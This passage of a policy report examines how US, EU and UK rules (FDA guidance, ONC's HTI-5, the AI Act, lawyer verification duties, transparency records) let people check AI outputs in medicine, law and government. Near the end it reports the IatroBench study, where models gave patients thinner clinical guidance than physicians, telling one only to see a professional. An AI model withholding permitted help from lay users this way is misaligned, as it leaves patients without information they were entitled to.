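The January 2026 changes also gave companies more freedom. The FDA does not intend to enforce its device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, provided that only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. One example is a tool that summarises a radiologist's written findings and proposes a diagnosis for the radiologist to review. Lotter, a commentator quoted in AuntMinnie's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*, says the FDA would have regulated such a tool under the previous guidance. A tool that analyses the scan itself is still a device, and so is software that advises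 patients directly.

### Source attributes in health-record software

A different federal office, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), certifies the software that American hospitals and doctors use to keep patient records. An earlier ONC rule, HTI-1, required developers to supply "source attributes" for predictive tools. These attributes, which the California Attorney General's Office (2026) compares to a nutrition label, include the tool's intended use and patients, its known risks, the nature of its training data and how the developer validated it externally.

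ONC has withdrawn this requirement. According to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026), the new rule, HTI-5, appeared on 28 October 2026 and takes effect on 28 December. It removes the duties to support source attributes and to let users view and change them, and it no longer requires developers to manage the risks of predictive tools. Developers may still have obligations under customer contracts, anti-discrimination law and, for devices, FDA rules.

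ONC reasoned in part that, according to developers, most clinical users did not engage with the information. That is a good reason to keep it off a busy nurse's screen but a weaker reason to stop requiring it, because a hospital mainly needs it when choosing or reviewing a tool. If the developer validated a kidney tool only on patients over 65, the hospital should know that before staff use it for a 50-year-old man.

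Source attributes describe a tool as a whole, so they are of very little use for checking one answer. A tool with an excellent label could still cite a guideline for something the guideline does not recommend. A citation, a list of steps or a summary beside each answer would not have satisfied the rule for predictive tools, since none of them describes the training data or the validation. The rule complemented checks of individual answers, and removing it will affect hospitals more than nurses.

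### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act sets its strictest duties for systems it classes as high-risk. These include tools that help courts research and apply the law, help authorities examine asylum claims, assess eligibility for public benefits, or prioritise emergency patients. AI in many medical devices is also high-risk, under a separate part of the Act. A research tool used only by a private law firm is normally not high-risk.

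Amendments in 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Three articles affect what a user or an investigator could check.

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to record events automatically. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system, but for most systems the article does not specify what the logs must contain. If a log stored the question, the retrieved passages and the answer, an investigator could confirm that a cited passage had reached the model, but not that it influenced the answer. A log with only times and error codes would not help anyone check support or faithfulness. Providers and deployers (the organisations that use the system) must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months.

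Article 13 requires the provider to give deployers instructions that cover accuracy, known risks and how to interpret the output. Like source attributes, these instructions describe the system as a whole. A hospital could learn from them that a tool performs poorly on rare diseases, but it could not use them to check a particular diagnosis.

Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on automated advice) and override the output. Citations or reasoning steps could help make this oversight effective, but the article requires neither. A system like the Home Office's asylum pilot, whose summaries had no references to the transcript, might still comply in the EU if officials had the transcript and enough time to read it.

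Under Article 86, a person has the right to ask for a clear explanation if an organisation bases a decision on the output of a listed high-risk system and the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The explanation must cover the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

This is a limited kind of faithfulness, because the explanation must truthfully describe how the organisation reached its decision, not how the model computed its output. Suppose an official refuses a disability benefit after reading an AI summary of the claim. The authority would have to explain how she used the summary and why she refused the claim. A copy of the model's reasoning steps would not be enough, because it would not show what the official did. An explanation of the "main elements" may also leave out the detail the claimant most wants to check.

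The right to an explanation under Article 86 covers almost all the listed uses, but not AI that is high-risk only because it is part of a regulated product. A patient who receives poor advice from diagnostic software may therefore have no such right. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed duties, so it is less clear whether the new dates apply to it.

### Lawyers' duty to verify

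Rules for lawyers focus on the finished work. The American Bar Association applied its model rules of conduct to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024. The opinion is advisory, and each state sets its own binding rules. Before filing anything in court, a lawyer should check AI output for false statements of law or fact, misleading arguments and missing controlling authority.

The opinion therefore covers correctness, support and an important part of completeness. It doesn't require faithfulness, because a court needs to know whether a case supports the argument, not how the software found it. A lawyer can use a citation to start checking, but citations, displayed steps and AI summaries of the case do not fulfill the duty.

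Under the opinion, the amount of checking depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who has tested a tool on a small set of contracts and found its summaries accurate may not need to reread every contract in a larger set. Testing a sample saves time but can miss rare errors. If a tool overlooks an important clause in 2% of contracts, a lawyer who tests it on 30 has about a 55% chance of seeing no omissions (0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55). If she then uses it on 1,000 contracts, she should expect about 20 summaries to omit an important clause.

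The leading English ruling is *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey*, decided in June 2025 together with a second case involving false citations. The court held that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources, such as the official database of legislation and the National Archives' collection of judgments, before relying on them. The duty also covers research by someone else, as in the second case, where a solicitor relied on citations that his client had found using AI.

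This rules out asking a chatbot to confirm its own citation. It also means a link in a research tool is useful only if it leads to the authoritative text and the lawyer reads it. The ruling mainly concerns correctness and support, but barristers have a separate duty to take reasonable steps to put all relevant decisions and legislation before the court. A barrister who confirmed that every case in an AI draft was real could still breach that duty by missing a contrary decision.

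Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs a filing certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry and that existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports their legal claims. The rule applies whether or not they used AI. New York's model rule requires a similar certification for filings prepared with AI. Neither rule lets the other side inspect the exchange with the AI system.

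### Public records of government tools

The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a common format for public bodies to describe the algorithmic tools they use. Government policy, not an act of Parliament, requires central departments, and some of the bodies they sponsor, to publish a record if a tool deals directly with the public or significantly influences decisions that affect the public. Departments can withhold information in some cases, such as when publishing it would harm national security.

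A record covers the tool's purpose and owner, the model and data behind it, how staff review its output, and how people can challenge a decision. For example, the official description of Consult, the tool that sorts consultation responses, covers how it drafts and merges themes. A resident who objected to a plan could not use the description to find out which themes Consult assigned to her response.

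The standard requires a description of the tool. It doesn't cover whether a particular output is supported, faithful or complete, so adding citations, reasoning steps or summaries to the output would not satisfy it. The description may still help a journalist or a member of Parliament ask better questions, and it may be how a person first learns that a department uses AI.

### What each person can obtain

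Karnatak and colleagues argue that if a company cannot disclose its sources, reasoning or model internals, nobody should present its system as trustworthy for high-stakes work without a substitute, such as an independent audit or a way to contest the output. Access now depends largely on who holds the information. The table shows who can usually inspect what, though contracts and local law can change this.

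| Who | Output | Cited text | Retrieved passages and logs | Model version | Internal reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician, lawyer or official | Yes | Yes, if the tool links to it or they can find it | Only what the screen shows | Sometimes | Usually a summary at most |
| Hospital, law firm or ministry | Yes | Usually | If its own system or its contract provides them | If the vendor tells it | Raw steps only if it runs an open model |
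| Patient, client or applicant | Only if it is in their file or someone shares it | If they learn what the source was | Rarely without legal action | Rarely, though a public record may name the model | Almost never |
| Opposing party or court | The filed document, but not usually the AI draft | Yes | Usually only through a court order | Usually only through a court order | Unlikely |
| Regulator | On request, for products it oversees | Yes | On request, if someone kept them | On request | Uncertain |
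| Company selling the tool | If it stores users' sessions | Yes | If it stores them | Usually | A summary, unless it also runs the model |
| Developer of the underlying model | If its contract lets it keep the data | If the tool sent it to the model | Only what the tool sent to the model | Yes | Yes, while it keeps the record |

The company selling a legal or medical tool often holds the search results, while a different company holds the model's raw reasoning. An investigator may have to ask both for records to reconstruct how a single answer was produced.

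Suppose the man with high blood pressure and kidney disease is an American patient. Years ago, his face swelled after he took an ACE inhibitor, a common type of blood pressure drug, and he told the clinic about this. Patients who have had this reaction should not normally take an ACE inhibitor again. An AI tool nevertheless recommends one, citing a guideline that recommends the drug for many people with kidney disease. His doctor prescribes it, his face swells again, and he disputes the advice.

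The patient can start with his medical record, since federal privacy law gives him access to records the clinic used to make decisions about him. The record shows the earlier reaction and the new prescription, but it contains the AI's recommendation only if someone saved it there.

He can also read the cited guideline, which does support the general recommendation but doesn't explain why the tool recommended the drug despite his reaction. Either the record software never passed his reaction to the model, or the model received it and still recommended the drug. The clinic would need to fix its software in the first case and reconsider the tool in the second.

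A log of what the software sent to the model would settle this. If the vendor keeps the log outside his medical record, his request may not cover it. The clinic can ask for the log if its contract allows, but it has little incentive to look for evidence against itself. If he sues, a court could order the clinic and the vendor to produce the log, provided they have not deleted it. In practice, most patients have no other way to get it.

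Even with the log, he might not learn why the model ignored the reaction. The model's developer may have kept the raw reasoning, but the real cause might not appear in it.

A patient who asks a chatbot for a second opinion might get a less useful answer than his doctor would. Karnatak and colleagues describe IatroBench (Gringras, 2026), which gave models the same clinical cases framed as questions from a patient or from a physician. Across five models, the physician's version drew more complete guidance. In one example, a psychiatrist received detailed advice on safely reducing a drug dose, while a patient with the same problem was told only to see a professional.

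In the EU, Article 86 would probably not help him if the tool was high-risk only as a medical device. He could use data protection law to request his personal data, which might include what the clinic sent to the tool. If he waited more than six months, the clinic or the vendor might have deleted the logs.

### The objection that users carry the burden

Hospitals and clinicians object that rules like these make them responsible for checking tools they did not build. TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* (2026) reports that the American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the decision-support requirements unchanged. According to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026), hospital and clinician commenters said that ending standard disclosures would shift the work of vetting AI onto healthcare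 providers. Provider groups have made a similar case to the FDA. Vaidya's *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (2026) reports that they want technology companies to answer for the safety and performance of generative AI devices, because the companies are best equipped to evaluate them.

Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) quotes ONC's reply that customers probably already pay for the functions that certification used to require. If developers now charge for them separately, customers will at least see the price. ONC also assumes that developers will spend their savings on innovation instead of lowering prices.

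This doesn't answer the hospitals' main concern. A separate price is useful only if the developer offers the information, and a small rural clinic has less power than a large hospital chain to insist on it in a contract. ONC has said it may return to AI oversight in a later rule.

A lawyer is well placed to check whether an individual citation supports her argument, because she knows her client's facts, has access to the law and decides what to file. The rules for lawyers depend on this. If responsibility passed to the software company, she would have less reason to read the case, and her client could still lose.

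That reply is much weaker for faults that appear only across many answers. A nurse can check one blood pressure target against a guideline, but that check won't show her that the tool gives worse advice to patients with rare diseases. The developer can test for this, and so can a hospital with enough records and staff. Karnatak and colleagues add that professionals differ in time, expertise, institutional support and access to databases, so the same duty to verify exposes some to more risk than others. They suggest that developers share the work by designing tools that separate generated text from retrieved text, decline to confirm claims they can't support, and direct users to an authoritative source.

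The FDA is considering an approach that would rely less on users. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. One idea, according to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), is a "competency assessment" loosely modelled on the training of doctors, with benchmark tests followed by confirmation in clinical use. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA also acknowledges that some users may not be able to identify wrong outputs, and questions whether telling patients to "talk to your doctor" makes a tool's advice any less directive.

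The paper is not a rule or even draft guidance. It covers only devices, so a tool that is exempt because clinicians can review the basis for its output would not undergo the new assessment. The clinician's own check would remain the main safeguard for those tools.
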